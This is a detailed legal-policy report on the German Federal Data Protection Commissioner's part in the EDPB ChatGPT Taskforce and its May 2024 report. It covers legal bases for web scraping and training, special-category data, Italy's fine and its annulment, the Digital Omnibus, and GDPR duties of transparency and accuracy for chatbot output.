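# Germany's Federal Data Protection Commissioner and the European ChatGPT Taskforce Report of May 2024

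## How the taskforce began and what part the BfDI had in it

The ChatGPT Taskforce is a working group in which Europe's data protection authorities coordinate their investigations of OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where those authorities agree on how to apply EU data protection law, created it in April 2023, two weeks after the Italian authority had stopped ChatGPT in Italy. On 23 May 2024 the group presented an interim report with its first views on how that law applies to a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to write its own. The Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (BfDI, a name for both the office and its holder) represents Germany on the board. Within Germany, however, the data protection authorities of the federal states, not the BfDI, supervise companies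 such as OpenAI.

### Personal data, controllers and legal bases

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers personal data, meaning any information about a living person who can be identified from it, directly or by combining details. Examples include a name in an online newspaper article and a remark about a colleague that a user types into a chatbot. The person the data are about is called the data subject. The controller decides why and how to process the data, and the authorities treat OpenAI as the controller for ChatGPT.

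A controller may process personal data only on one of the six legal bases in Article 6 GDPR. Three matter for ChatGPT: the data subject's consent, the performance of a contract with the data subject, and the controller's legitimate interest, which allows necessary processing without consent unless the data subject's interests outweigh it. Being publicly available on the web does not give a controller a legal basis for processing the data. The controller must also tell people what it does with their data, keep the data accurate, and answer requests to see, correct or delete it. Under Article 58, each national authority can order a controller to hand over information, audit it, and restrict or ban its processing. Fines for the most serious infringements can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

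### Italy stops the service

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, provisionally ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately. The Garante found that OpenAI had not properly informed its users or the people whose data it had collected for training, and it saw no legal basis for that mass collection. ChatGPT sometimes made false statements about real people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms set a minimum of 13. Ten days before the order, a software fault had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details to other users. OpenAI responded to the order by blocking access from Italy.

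The block lasted four weeks. On 11 April the Garante listed its conditions for lifting the order, with 30 April as the main deadline. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training. It had to change its legal basis for training from a contract with the user to consent or legitimate interest. It also had to let people object to the use of their data, whether or not they had ever used ChatGPT, and have false statements about themselves corrected or, where correction was technically impossible, deleted. New users had to pass an age check. A public information campaign and fuller age verification could follow later. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, and the Garante continued its investigation.

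### The taskforce and its mandate

Italy's order applied only in Italy, but ChatGPT was also available in other authorities' countries. Gizmodo reported that Spain's authority asked the EDPB to take up the matter because of the chatbot's possible impact on privacy. The board's members discussed the Italian action and decided to set up a taskforce on 13 April 2023, according to the date in the regulatory database Digital Policy Alert. A statement quoted by Reuters said the taskforce was meant "to foster cooperation and to exchange information on possible enforcement actions". A source at one national authority told Reuters that member states hoped to align their policies after Italy's move, but that this would take time.

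It took more than a year. The taskforce worked for nine months on that one sentence of purpose before the EDPB, at its plenary meeting of 16 January 2024, specified the mandate and asked for a public report on the interim results. The outcome, the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024), lists the three tasks:

- to exchange information between authorities about their contacts with OpenAI and their current enforcement work on ChatGPT;
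- to help them coordinate what they tell the public about that work;
- to identify quickly the issues on which their separate proceedings need a common approach.

All three are coordination tasks. The taskforce cannot give OpenAI orders, fine it, or settle a dispute between two authorities that read the GDPR differently. Those powers remain chiefly with the national authorities, several of which had by then opened investigations of OpenAI under Article 58.

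The board wanted the report by the end of March 2024. The taskforce missed that date, and the report was not on the agenda of the EDPB's *92nd Plenary meeting* (2024) in mid-April. The members discussed a related project there, guidelines on data scraping (the automatic collection of content from web pages) for training AI. Several authorities had offered to help write them, but none would take the lead, so the members postponed the decision. They approved a mandate on generative AI on 23 May, at the same meeting where they received the taskforce report.

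The minutes of that meeting, the EDPB's *93rd Plenary meeting* (2024), are the best evidence of the report's legal status. The chair stressed that the text would "not be an EDPB report", because the board was mainly providing a platform for the authorities to work together. One of the taskforce's coordinators then explained that it contained preliminary views on certain points and did not prejudge any authority's analysis in its own investigation. The annex contained a sample questionnaire for authorities to send to OpenAI. The members took note of the report and decided to publish it, and the EDPB posted it on its website the next day.

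The EDPB's members "took note" of the taskforce report, and the board published it without adopting it. Immediately afterwards, the members adopted an opinion on facial recognition at airports, by 16 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. National authorities must take "utmost account" of a formal opinion like this under Article 64 GDPR, but they have no such duty towards the taskforce report. An authority that disagrees with the report can depart from it, though it would have to explain why to colleagues who had helped to draft it. The law firm William Fry, in *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, presented the report as the first official EDPB document with the board's preliminary views on the GDPR and AI, which goes further than the chair did.

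### Which authority could act

The GDPR applies to OpenAI even if it has no office in Europe, because the company offers its service to people there. But having an EU establishment affects which authority may act against a company. Under the one-stop-shop system, a company with its main EU establishment in one country normally deals chiefly with that country's authority, the lead authority, on cross-border matters. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they object and cannot reach agreement with the lead authority, the EDPB makes a binding decision on the dispute.

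Until February 2024 OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so no lead authority was responsible for ChatGPT. The BfDI's *32. Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2024), its activity report for 2023, states that each European authority was therefore responsible for checking ChatGPT in its own area. This allowed Italy to act alone and immediately, but it also meant that some thirty countries could examine the same training data and reach different results, with no procedure to reconcile them. The BfDI defended the taskforce on this ground, as a way to harmonise the investigations, pool the authorities' efforts and keep the application of the GDPR coherent.

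On 15 February 2024, OpenAI came under the one-stop-shop through its Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited. The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* reported that the Irish authority would take primary responsibility for supervising OpenAI. The national authorities already investigating processing from before that date remained responsible for it, and the taskforce continued to coordinate their investigations.

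The taskforce report appeared three months after the end of the arrangement that had made the taskforce necessary. It was still relevant because OpenAI had collected the training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, well before February 2024 and continued to offer those models afterwards. The date determines which authorities are responsible, but the technical facts before and after it are largely the same.

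### The split inside Germany

Germany has 18 data protection authorities, the BfDI and 17 in the states, because Bavaria has one for its public bodies and another for private companies. The BfDI supervises federal ministries and agencies, as well as telecommunications and postal companies, under the Federal Data Protection Act and the laws on telecommunications and post. Section 40 of the Act leaves other private companies, including OpenAI, to the state authorities. The BfDI is still responsible for supervising a federal ministry that lets its staff use ChatGPT.

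Germany has one vote in the EDPB, and under section 17 the BfDI is the country's joint representative. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, elects the head of a state authority as deputy. Section 18 binds the representative to a common position, which the federal and state authorities first try to reach by agreement. If they fail, the lead German authority proposes one. If there is no lead authority, the representative and the deputy do so. The proposal stands unless a simple majority adopts a different position, with the federation and each state having one vote.

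Under Section 19, the lead state authority in a European procedure is the one where the company has its main or only German establishment. The section also covers complaints sent to the wrong authority. If a woman in Mainz had complained to the BfDI in 2023 that ChatGPT made false statements about her, the BfDI would have had to forward her complaint to the authority in Rhineland-Palatinate, where she lives, because OpenAI had no German establishment. Several state authorities questioned OpenAI in 2023. The BfDI therefore worked on ChatGPT mainly at the European level, where it had to represent a German position that it could not decide alone.

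### What the BfDI did

Ulrich Kelber was Federal Commissioner while the taskforce prepared its report. The clearest evidence of the BfDI's part is the activity report he sent to the Bundestag, the federal parliament, on 20 March 2024. In it, the BfDI wrote that the taskforce was part of the EDPB's technology subgroup and that BfDI staff in the taskforce were then drafting a report on the results of the investigations, for publication in the first quarter of 2024.

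This is good evidence that BfDI staff worked on the text, since it comes from the office itself and dates from the drafting period. It does not show how many took part, which passages they wrote or what positions they argued for, and neither do the other documents. The taskforce report lists only the taskforce as its author. The EDPB minutes of 23 May do not name the coordinator who presented it, and the members had declared that discussion confidential. A separate section of the activity report, on new EDPB taskforces, lists the BfDI and the French authority as coordinators of one on international engagement, but does not cover the ChatGPT taskforce.

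The BfDI also kept the state authorities informed through the Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK), where federal and state authorities meet. It reported to them by video conference on 24 January 2024, eight days after the EDPB had specified the mandate. According to the minutes of the DSK's *1. Zwischenkonferenz 2024 der unabhängigen Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden des Bundes und der Länder* (2024), the BfDI said that the EDPB had settled the scope of the mandate and wanted the report and results by the end of the first quarter. ChatGPT was one point in the BfDI's general report from Brussels, and the minutes contain no German decision on it.

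Neither these DSK minutes nor the EDPB's minutes of May 2024 name a state authority that sent staff to the taskforce. The EDPB's attendance list has a single entry for Germany, which may cover people from more than one office. These documents therefore confirm only the BfDI's work in the taskforce, though state authorities may also have taken part. The DSK's own AI taskforce, the "Taskforce KI" under Rhineland-Palatinate, includes both BfDI and state staff, but it is a separate German body with different tasks.

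The BfDI also heard the Italian reasoning directly through a second forum, the International Working Group on Data Protection in Technology, which it had chaired since March 2021. The group is known as the Berlin Group after the city where it began in 1983, and it brings together experts from authorities around the world, universities, think tanks and non-governmental organisations. More than forty members met in Rome on 6 and 7 June 2023 at the Garante's invitation, and the Garante's staff told them about their action on ChatGPT, especially the background to the temporary ban. The group then decided to write a paper on large language models. By its December meeting in Ottawa, it had sped up work on the paper and aimed to finish it in the first half of 2024. The Berlin Group issues recommendations and has no enforcement role, so the Rome meeting was an exchange of experience and not a step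 in any proceeding against OpenAI.

The same activity report describes the BfDI's work on two international texts about generative AI in 2023. In June the data protection authorities of the G7 countries said in a joint statement that existing data protection law covers the development, training and operation of such systems. In October the Global Privacy Assembly, an association of more than 130 authorities, passed a resolution calling for a suitable legal basis at every stage of a system's life. BfDI staff contributed to both. These texts show what the office defended publicly while the taskforce worked in private, but they don't record what its staff argued within the taskforce.

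Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider became BfDI in September 2024, more than three months after the report came out, so she was involved only in what followed. The BfDI's *34. Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026), which covers 2025, opens with an interview in which she called large language models a major challenge for principles such as transparency and purpose limitation, because lawmakers fifty years ago had quite different kinds of processing in mind. Her office consulted researchers, companies, public bodies and civil society about AI, in particular about legal bases and the enforcement of data subjects' rights. It used the results for a guide to AI in federal authorities, which the BfDI supervises.

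### From ChatGPT to AI enforcement

The taskforce continued after the report's publication. Its coordinator had told the board in May 2024 that members would keep discussing the open legal questions there. Its job then changed because of another chatbot, DeepSeek. On 30 January 2025 the Garante ordered the Chinese companies behind DeepSeek to limit their processing of Italian users' data, much as it had done with OpenAI two years before. Authorities in France, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg and elsewhere were also questioning DeepSeek, according to The Star's *DeepSeek may face further regulatory actions, EU privacy watchdog says* (2025).

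The minutes of the EDPB's *102nd Plenary meeting* (2025) record that on 11 February the members considered that the taskforce's scope should grow to cover AI enforcement in general and that it should be the forum for coordination on DeepSeek. The EDPB's public announcement (2025) reported a decision "to create a taskforce on AI enforcement", which sounds like a new body. The minutes are more precise, since they show that the existing group received a wider remit.

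At the same meeting the members decided to set up a quick response team for urgent and sensitive cases. It was to coordinate the authorities closely "without entailing any limitation on the powers" of each to act. As in 2023, an authority that wants to stop a chatbot at short notice, as the Garante has now done twice, can do so without asking the others first.

In mid-February 2026, the EDPB page for the taskforce report still had only the May 2024 text and no final version. The BfDI's report for 2025, dated May 2026, has a chapter on the EDPB but no heading for the taskforce. These sources don't show whether the taskforce still meets or how far its work has moved from OpenAI to other companies.

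## Judging whether scraping and training have a legal basis

An authority competent to examine ChatGPT must next decide whether OpenAI had a legal basis for collecting and using the data. Under Article 5(2) GDPR, the company must be able to prove that it had one. For special categories of data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions, it also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9(2).

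### Five stages of processing

The taskforce split the processing into five stages:

1. collecting the training data, by web scraping or by reusing existing datasets;
2. pre-processing the data, for example by filtering them;
3. training the model;
4. receiving users' prompts and producing output;
5. training the model on those prompts.

Each stage needs its own legal basis because it serves a different purpose and often affects different people. A contract with a user may cover answering that user's questions, but it cannot cover scraping a newspaper article about someone who has never opened an account. An authority that assessed the whole service at once could overlook the lack of a legal basis for scraping because there was a sound one for answering prompts. The taskforce saw particular risks in collection, pre-processing and training, because scraping gathers details about many aspects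 of people's lives from many sources.

The EDPB took the same approach in its formal opinion on AI models, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It added that the stages can form one processing activity or several, and may have different controllers.

### Legitimate interest, step by step

OpenAI relies on legitimate interest for scraping, pre-processing and training. Consent is hardly an option, since a scraper has no contact with most of the people whose data it copies. According to the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026), a developer also cannot infer consent from the fact that a website does not block scrapers. The taskforce described the three steps of the legitimate interest test only briefly, and the EDPB has since explained them in Opinion 28/2024 and the draft guidelines.

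The controller's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative. This test is easy for OpenAI to meet, because the EDPB lists developing a chatbot to assist users among the interests that may qualify. If a developer has not yet decided how a model will be used, the EDPB recommends that it at least state the model's aim, including whether that aim is commercial or scientific.

Necessity is harder to show. The processing must serve the stated purpose, and there must be no equally effective way that intrudes less on people. A language model needs a great deal of text, but not everyone's real name and telephone number. The EDPB suggests replacing names and email addresses with fake ones, a method it considers particularly suitable for training language models. It also writes that narrowing the collection, instead of scraping a wide part of the internet, "may be crucial". But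 it does not prohibit training on large volumes of data or give a figure for how much is too much. Only OpenAI can readily test how much worse GPT-4 would have been with less text, so an authority depends heavily on the company's own evidence.

The last step is to weigh OpenAI's interest against the data subjects' interest in controlling their own data. People who feel watched may also write less freely online. Scraping weighs heavily here because it indiscriminately collects a lot of data about a lot of people. Much also depends on what data subjects could reasonably expect. In the EDPB's draft guidelines, for example, someone who uploads content to an open platform that allows scraping, and tells its users so, can expect AI developers to collect it. Someone cannot expect this on a platform that prohibits the use of its users' data for AI and keeps crawlers out with a robots.txt file (instructions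 to automated visitors) and CAPTCHA tests.

Many old forums and blogs fall between these examples, because their operators neither banned scraping nor warned of it. Recital 47 of the GDPR refers to what people could expect when the controller collected their data. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so it gathered the original training data before most people had heard of such a service. This weakens any argument that they should have expected their data to be used this way.

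### Safeguards and the burden of proof

Safeguards can shift the balancing test in favour of a controller whose interests would otherwise be outweighed. *The Data Brief*, published by the London barristers' chambers 5 Essex, quotes the taskforce's main examples: precise collection criteria, leaving out certain types of data or sources, and deleting or anonymising scraped personal data before training. As William Fry pointed out, the burden of proof is on OpenAI to show that its measures work.

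Measures that the GDPR already requires do not count as extra safeguards, and the EDPB has changed which measures it treats as required. In Opinion 28/2024 it listed respect for robots.txt files among the measures that can help a controller in the balancing test. In the draft guidelines it treats leaving out websites that clearly oppose scraping as part of data minimisation, the duty to collect no more than necessary. A developer that ignores such files would therefore have to explain a breach of that duty, and respecting them would count for less in the balancing test.

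Suppose, for illustration, that the scraped text contains ten million personal details and a filter catches 99 percent of them. That would leave 100,000 in the training data, and even a filter that caught 99.9 percent would leave 10,000. The remaining details are likely to be the ones that are hard to detect, such as a sentence about a neighbour's divorce, which has no fixed format that a program could recognise as it would a telephone number. To prove that the filter caught 99 percent, OpenAI would have to check samples of the text for details that the filter had missed.

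The draft guidelines contain one example of a text generator that would generally pass the balancing test. Its developer uses only freely accessible sources where the data subjects themselves have clearly made the content public, and excludes copyrighted material whose owners object to text mining. The developer also limits how far the model memorises and repeats its training data, restricts harmful output, helps people exercise their rights and names its sources publicly. These conditions are far stricter than those of a general web scrape, which also collects what people write about each other. In a contrasting example, a company that builds a voice generator from online recordings without any additional protection cannot rely on legitimate interest.

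### Health, religion and other special categories

Even if processing passes the balancing test, Article 9 GDPR forbids it for special categories of data unless an exception applies. The obvious candidate for web pages is Article 9(2)(e), which covers data that the data subject has "manifestly made public". The taskforce accepted that this exception could apply in principle, but not merely because anyone can open the page. It followed a 2023 judgment of the EU Court of Justice against Meta, under which the data subject must have intended, "explicitly and by a clear affirmative action", to make the data accessible to the general public.

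A crawler cannot establish this for billions of pages. The law firm Philip Lee noted that the taskforce considered it hardly possible to examine large scraped datasets case by case. The taskforce therefore called for filters during collection and immediately afterwards to exclude or delete special categories of data.

But no filter is perfect, and another passage in the Meta judgment makes this a problem. If a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at that time, Article 9 prohibits processing the whole set if even one sensitive item lacks an exception. A single diagnosis among the 100,000 details left in the calculation above would be enough. A strict reading would make almost any large scrape unlawful, however good the filter. The taskforce wrote that safeguards could contribute to meeting the requirements, which does not resolve the problem. The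 EDPB quoted the Meta passage in Opinion 28/2024 but left special categories outside the scope of its analysis.

It proposed a way out in the draft guidelines, borrowed from a 2019 judgment on search engines, *GC and Others*. There the court held that the prohibition applies to a search engine operator only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". An AI developer could use this reasoning if it meets four conditions:

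- its processing resembles that of a search engine in relevant ways;
- it collects special categories only incidentally, despite measures to prevent this;
- it can hardly tell in advance whether they are in the data;
- it takes effective measures to stop them from spreading.

Those measures include deleting such data as soon as the developer finds them, testing whether attackers can extract them from the model, and filtering and monitoring its output. The EDPB stresses that this is not a general exemption. A chatbot may not resemble a search engine closely enough for the comparison to hold. A search engine can remove a link from its results, but the EDPB admits that a developer cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the EDPB for being candid about such limits but objects that it did not always adjust its requirements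 to them. The criticism seems fair for this test, since a developer must show that it has kept out data it may be unable to recognise.

### An invented example

In this invented case, a member of a cycling club wrote on its public forum in 2019, "Petra Lindner won't be riding this year, her MS is back." A crawler copies the page for training. The sentence is health data about Lindner, even though someone else wrote it.

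The developer has a legitimate interest in building a chatbot, but it doesn't need Lindner's name for that. The model could learn the same language from the sentence with an invented name. The balance of interests also favors Lindner, who did not publish the post, may not know it exists, and has good reason to keep her illness from an employer or insurer. The exception for data manifestly made public does not apply either, because her clubmate's post cannot count as her own act. It might apply if she had described her illness under her own name on a blog meant for everyone.

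A list of excluded websites might include patients' forums, but probably not a cycling club's. A filter that looks for "multiple sclerosis" could miss "MS". Replacing every name with a placeholder before training would help more, though people in the club might still recognise Lindner from the rest of the thread. If the sentence ends up in the dataset anyway and she complains, the draft guidelines require the developer to delete it when her request plausibly indicates that it concerns her health. The developer must also stop the chatbot from repeating it, since the trained model may retain the information.

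### Training on users' prompts

According to Ashurst's *EDPB ChatGPT Taskforce Report*, OpenAI also claims a legitimate interest in training on what users type and upload. Because the company deals directly with these users, it can explain its plans before collecting their data. The taskforce required OpenAI to inform users clearly and demonstrably that their content may be used for training. Whether it has done so is a factor in weighing its interest against theirs.

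Under Opinion 28/2024, authorities can also consider that users may expect a chatbot to remember what they wrote so that it can answer them better, without expecting the company to use it to change the service for everyone. The opinion adds that a company can strengthen its position by offering an unconditional right to opt out before the processing starts, which goes further than the GDPR's ordinary right to object.

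However, a notice to users doesn't inform the other people whose data appears in their prompts. A manager who pastes a sick employee's email into ChatGPT may have read OpenAI's notice, but the employee has not. The employee's position is close to that of someone whose data was scraped, and processing special categories of data again requires an exception under Article 9. The taskforce's brief remarks on prompts focus on informing the user and barely address this problem.

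### The missing verdict

The taskforce did not decide in its report whether OpenAI's reliance on legitimate interest was valid. The privacy writer Luiza Jarovsky called this the elephant in the room. As quoted in *EU ChatGPT Taskforce*, she argued that the EDPB should either explain why legitimate interest works differently for companies that scrape to train AI, or make them comply with the ordinary rules.

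The taskforce replied that the national investigations were still pending. This is a good reason not to judge OpenAI, but a weaker reason to leave open whether scraping most of the public web can ever pass the test, and under what conditions. The taskforce could have answered that general question without making a finding against any company.

On 4 September 2024 the Irish authority, by then responsible for OpenAI, asked the EDPB for a formal opinion on the general question. The board adopted Opinion 28/2024, which carries more weight than the taskforce report, on 17 December. The opinion confirmed that legitimate interest can support the development and use of AI models, but required a case-by-case examination. Under the opinion, scraping for training is therefore neither always unlawful nor lawful by default, and OpenAI's own case remains undecided.

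The opinion also covers what happens to a model if its developer trained it unlawfully:

- If the model still contains personal data and the same company operates it, the authority must judge case by case how far the original breach affects later use.
- If another company uses such a model, it must have made an appropriate check that the developer did not train it unlawfully. A finding by an authority or court is relevant to that check.
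- If the developer has truly made the model anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect its operation.

The first case matters most for ChatGPT because OpenAI both trained and operates its models, but the EDPB gave its least definite answer on that case. The EDPB also rejected the idea that every trained model is anonymous, although Hamburg's data protection authority had argued in 2024 that language models do not store personal data.

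### Italy's fine and the Rome court

Three days after the EDPB adopted its opinion, the Garante announced the result of its investigation. In a decision dated 2 November 2024, it had fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024) quotes the Garante's finding that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis".

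The court judgment on the case (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) describes the finding more narrowly. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not proved that it identified a legal basis for training before it began to process the data. This is a failure of accountability and does not mean legitimate interest could never have covered the training. The Garante also found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 data leak to it, had informed people inadequately, had no age checks and had not carried out the information campaign ordered in April 2023.

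OpenAI challenged the decision. On 21 March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision because the Garante was not competent to take it. The Garante had lawfully opened its sanction proceedings in January 2024, but OpenAI's Irish subsidiary became its recognised EU establishment on 15 February, and the judge held that the Garante should then have transferred the case to Ireland.

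The Garante had argued that it could still punish infringements completed before that date, and it had sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge rejected this distinction, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which pending proceedings move to the new lead authority unless another authority has already made a final decision. She added that an authority's competence cannot depend on first deciding what kind of infringement it is dealing with, and that other authorities had passed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

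This reasoning contradicts the assumption underlying the taskforce's later work that national authorities kept their cases about data processing that took place before February 2024. A first-instance judgment in Rome does not bind authorities in other countries, but any that fined OpenAI for its early training could now expect the same argument.

The judge did not examine OpenAI's other objections, including those on the legal basis. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stressed this after the full reasoning became public in May 2026. The annulment therefore does not show that OpenAI trained ChatGPT lawfully. On the court's reading, the Irish authority is responsible for deciding that.

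### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. It would amend the GDPR to state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. It would also create an exception for special categories of data that remain in the material despite safeguards.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, responded to the Digital Omnibus proposal in Joint Opinion 2/2026, adopted on 10 February 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2026). They considered a special provision on legitimate interest unnecessary because Opinion 28/2024 already allowed AI developers to use this basis in some cases, according to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* announcement. However,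 they welcomed an exception for leftover sensitive data, subject to conditions. The two positions are consistent, because guidelines alone may not be able to solve the problem created by the strict reading of Article 9. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* (2026) suggests that the measures in the draft scraping guidelines could show what safeguards such an exception would require. The consultation on that draft closed on 30 October 2026.

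The member states kept the Commission's idea. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the Council of the EU agreed a position on 21 October 2026 in which a new Article 88 bis would allow personal data to be processed for developing and operating AI on the basis of legitimate interest. In *AI* (2026), the campaign group noyb called this "digital expropriation" and warned of massive loopholes. Much depends on the final wording. Because the new article refers to Article 6(1)(f), a developer would presumably still have to show necessity and pass the balancing test, but it would no longer have to argue that training AI can be a legitimate interest. OpenAI would gain little, since establishing a legitimate interest was already the easiest step.

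The Council's text is a negotiating position, not law. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 and that its political camps were still far apart in early October. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a common text in negotiations with the Commission.

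## Judging fairness, transparency, accuracy and people's rights

Even with a legal basis, OpenAI must meet the GDPR's other duties towards data subjects. An authority can partly check compliance from outside the company by reading its terms and notices and asking ChatGPT about real people.

### Fairness

Article 5(1)(a) GDPR requires controllers to process personal data fairly. The taskforce interpreted this as prohibiting processing that is "unjustifiably detrimental, unlawfully discriminatory, unexpected or misleading" to the data subject, according to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. The taskforce concluded that a controller may not transfer the risks of its business to data subjects, for example through terms of use that make them responsible for what they type into the chat.

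According to the taskforce, a company that offers a chatbot to the public must assume that people will sooner or later enter personal data, and it stays responsible for what happens to those data even if its terms forbid users to enter them. Suppose a tenant pastes a letter from her landlord, including his bank details, into ChatGPT and asks for help with a reply. If OpenAI trained on the letter and ChatGPT later gave the bank details to a stranger, the taskforce would not accept the defence that OpenAI's terms had forbidden her to enter them.

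The tenant controls only what she asks, while OpenAI decides whether to store the letter, for how long, and whether to train on it. In *Data Subjects as Controllers*, Moerel and Storm used this argument against a discussion paper in which Hamburg's data protection authority held those who deploy chatbots responsible for their prompts and the resulting output. In the version published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they wrote that if the same applied to consumers, individuals would take on every duty under the GDPR without any meaningful influence on the chatbot beyond choosing to use it.

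If the tenant were responsible instead of OpenAI, the landlord might have nobody to hold to account. The GDPR does not apply to people who process data for purely personal or household purposes, although under recital 18 it still applies to the companies that provide the means for this. An employer whose staff use ChatGPT, by contrast, usually decides why it processes its customers' data and is then a controller itself.

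OpenAI had told the authorities how it planned to deal with these risks, but the taskforce had not yet examined the measures when it published its report. An examiner would compare the terms of use with what happens to a prompt, asking how long OpenAI keeps it, what the company removes before training, and whether its own tests have ever extracted one user's details from the model.

### Transparency for scraped data and for prompts

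The GDPR has separate rules for data that a controller collects from the data subject and data that it gets elsewhere. Article 14 covers the second case, which includes web scraping. The controller must inform each person within a month at the latest and tell them where the data came from. Article 14(5)(b) exempts the controller if doing this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

The taskforce accepted that a company scraping large amounts of data cannot practicably inform everyone affected. Hall Booth Smith's *EDPB ChatGPT Compliance GDPR* notes that, according to the taskforce, the exemption from the duty to inform them could apply only if OpenAI meets all its requirements. One requirement is to protect data subjects in other ways, including by making the information public. A notice on OpenAI's website formally makes it public, but people who have never used ChatGPT have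 little reason to look there. The media campaign that the Garante demanded in 2023 was one way to reach them.

An examiner would ask OpenAI why it could not contact people individually, and would check whether the public notice is specific enough to be useful. A former forum member would learn much more from a list of the main kinds of websites and the years of collection than from the phrase "publicly available information".

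Article 13 applies to prompts because users provide them directly. The controller must give the information when it collects the data, and there is no exemption for disproportionate effort. The notice about training that the taskforce required falls under this article. OpenAI must give this notice even though it lets users opt out, since an opt-out is of little use to someone who does not know about the training. To prove that it gave the information, OpenAI could use dated copies of its notices and of the screens that new users saw. Article 14 applies instead to the landlord in the example, because he did not provide the letter himself.

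A notice also has to cover uses other than training. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, September 2026) reports that OpenAI pays contractors to read real chats. It cites a 2025 ruling of the EU Court of Justice that the company that collects the data must inform users. Article 13 also requires controllers to name the recipients of the data or at least their categories. An authority would therefore have to check whether the notice tells users that other people might read their conversations.

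### Why a warning does not make an answer accurate

Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate. The controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify data that are inaccurate for the purpose of the processing. The taskforce distinguished input data, such as scraped pages and prompts, from output data, which is what ChatGPT writes.

This distinction matters because accurate training data does not guarantee accurate output. A model learns which words are likely to follow others and does not check each statement against a register of facts. Thousands of pages give the same date of birth for a former chancellor, so the most probable answer is usually right. For a person who appears on only a few pages, the model may make up a date, because a date is still the most probable continuation of "was born on". A page with a wrong date can still teach the model grammar. William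 Fry notes that the taskforce acknowledged that OpenAI processes the data to train the model, not to provide accurate information.

People who read ChatGPT's output usually want information. According to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, the taskforce wrote that the current training approach produces a model that "may also produce biased or made up outputs". It added that users are likely to take the answers as factually accurate, including those about individuals, whether or not they are. More fluent text gives readers fewer clues that the model invented it.

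The taskforce called on OpenAI to explain how ChatGPT generates its answers and how limited their reliability is. It said the explanation should expressly state that the text may be biased or made up even if grammatically correct. Such warnings help with transparency, but the taskforce found them "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*.

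The taskforce gave little explanation for this, but the conclusion is sound. A general warning does not show readers which sentence is false, and it leaves that sentence in the answer. The false sentence often harms someone other than the person reading the warning. A lawyer for noyb, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, similarly said that a company cannot spread false information and then add a small disclaimer that everything might be untrue.

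The accuracy principle covers only personal data, so some invented statements about identifiable people may fall outside it. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), Meyerdierks and Jansen say that whether such a statement is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. A user who asks for a comic story about a friend knows the result is fiction. But an answer to "Who is this person?" appears factual, so this distinction would not help OpenAI in the cases that people have complained about.

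### Technical impossibility and the missing threshold

The obvious objection to requiring accuracy is that no developer can guarantee that a language model's statements are true. OpenAI has argued that factual accuracy in such models "remains an area of active research". If the GDPR required every sentence to be correct, no company could lawfully offer a chatbot that answers questions about people.

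The taskforce said that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance", as The Decoder reported. This follows from Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires a controller to build the data protection principles into a system when it chooses how to process the data. A company therefore cannot excuse a breach by saying that the technology it chose is unable to meet those principles. It can restrict what the system does, for example by having it decline questions about private individuals.

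However, the taskforce's sentence is stricter than the accuracy principle. Article 5(1)(d) requires reasonable steps, which depend partly on what is technically possible. OpenAI cannot justify doing nothing by saying that perfect accuracy is impossible. But if it took every reasonable step and ChatGPT still made occasional mistakes, it could argue that it had complied. The taskforce did not explain how the two rules fit together.

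The report also set no permissible error rate and no method for measuring error rates. It did not address whether a wrong birthday and an invented conviction call for the same precautions, or whether a chatbot should stay silent when it has too little information. It may have gone no further because its findings were a "common denominator" among national authorities whose investigations were still open.

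The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has been somewhat more specific. In its response to a consultation, the ICO said that the statistical accuracy a model needs, meaning how often its output is correct, depends on the model's purpose. According to the ICO's *Generative AI third call for evidence*, developers should put controls in place to prevent a model from being used for purposes for which it is not accurate enough. These could include contract terms for business customers and analysis of how customers use the model.

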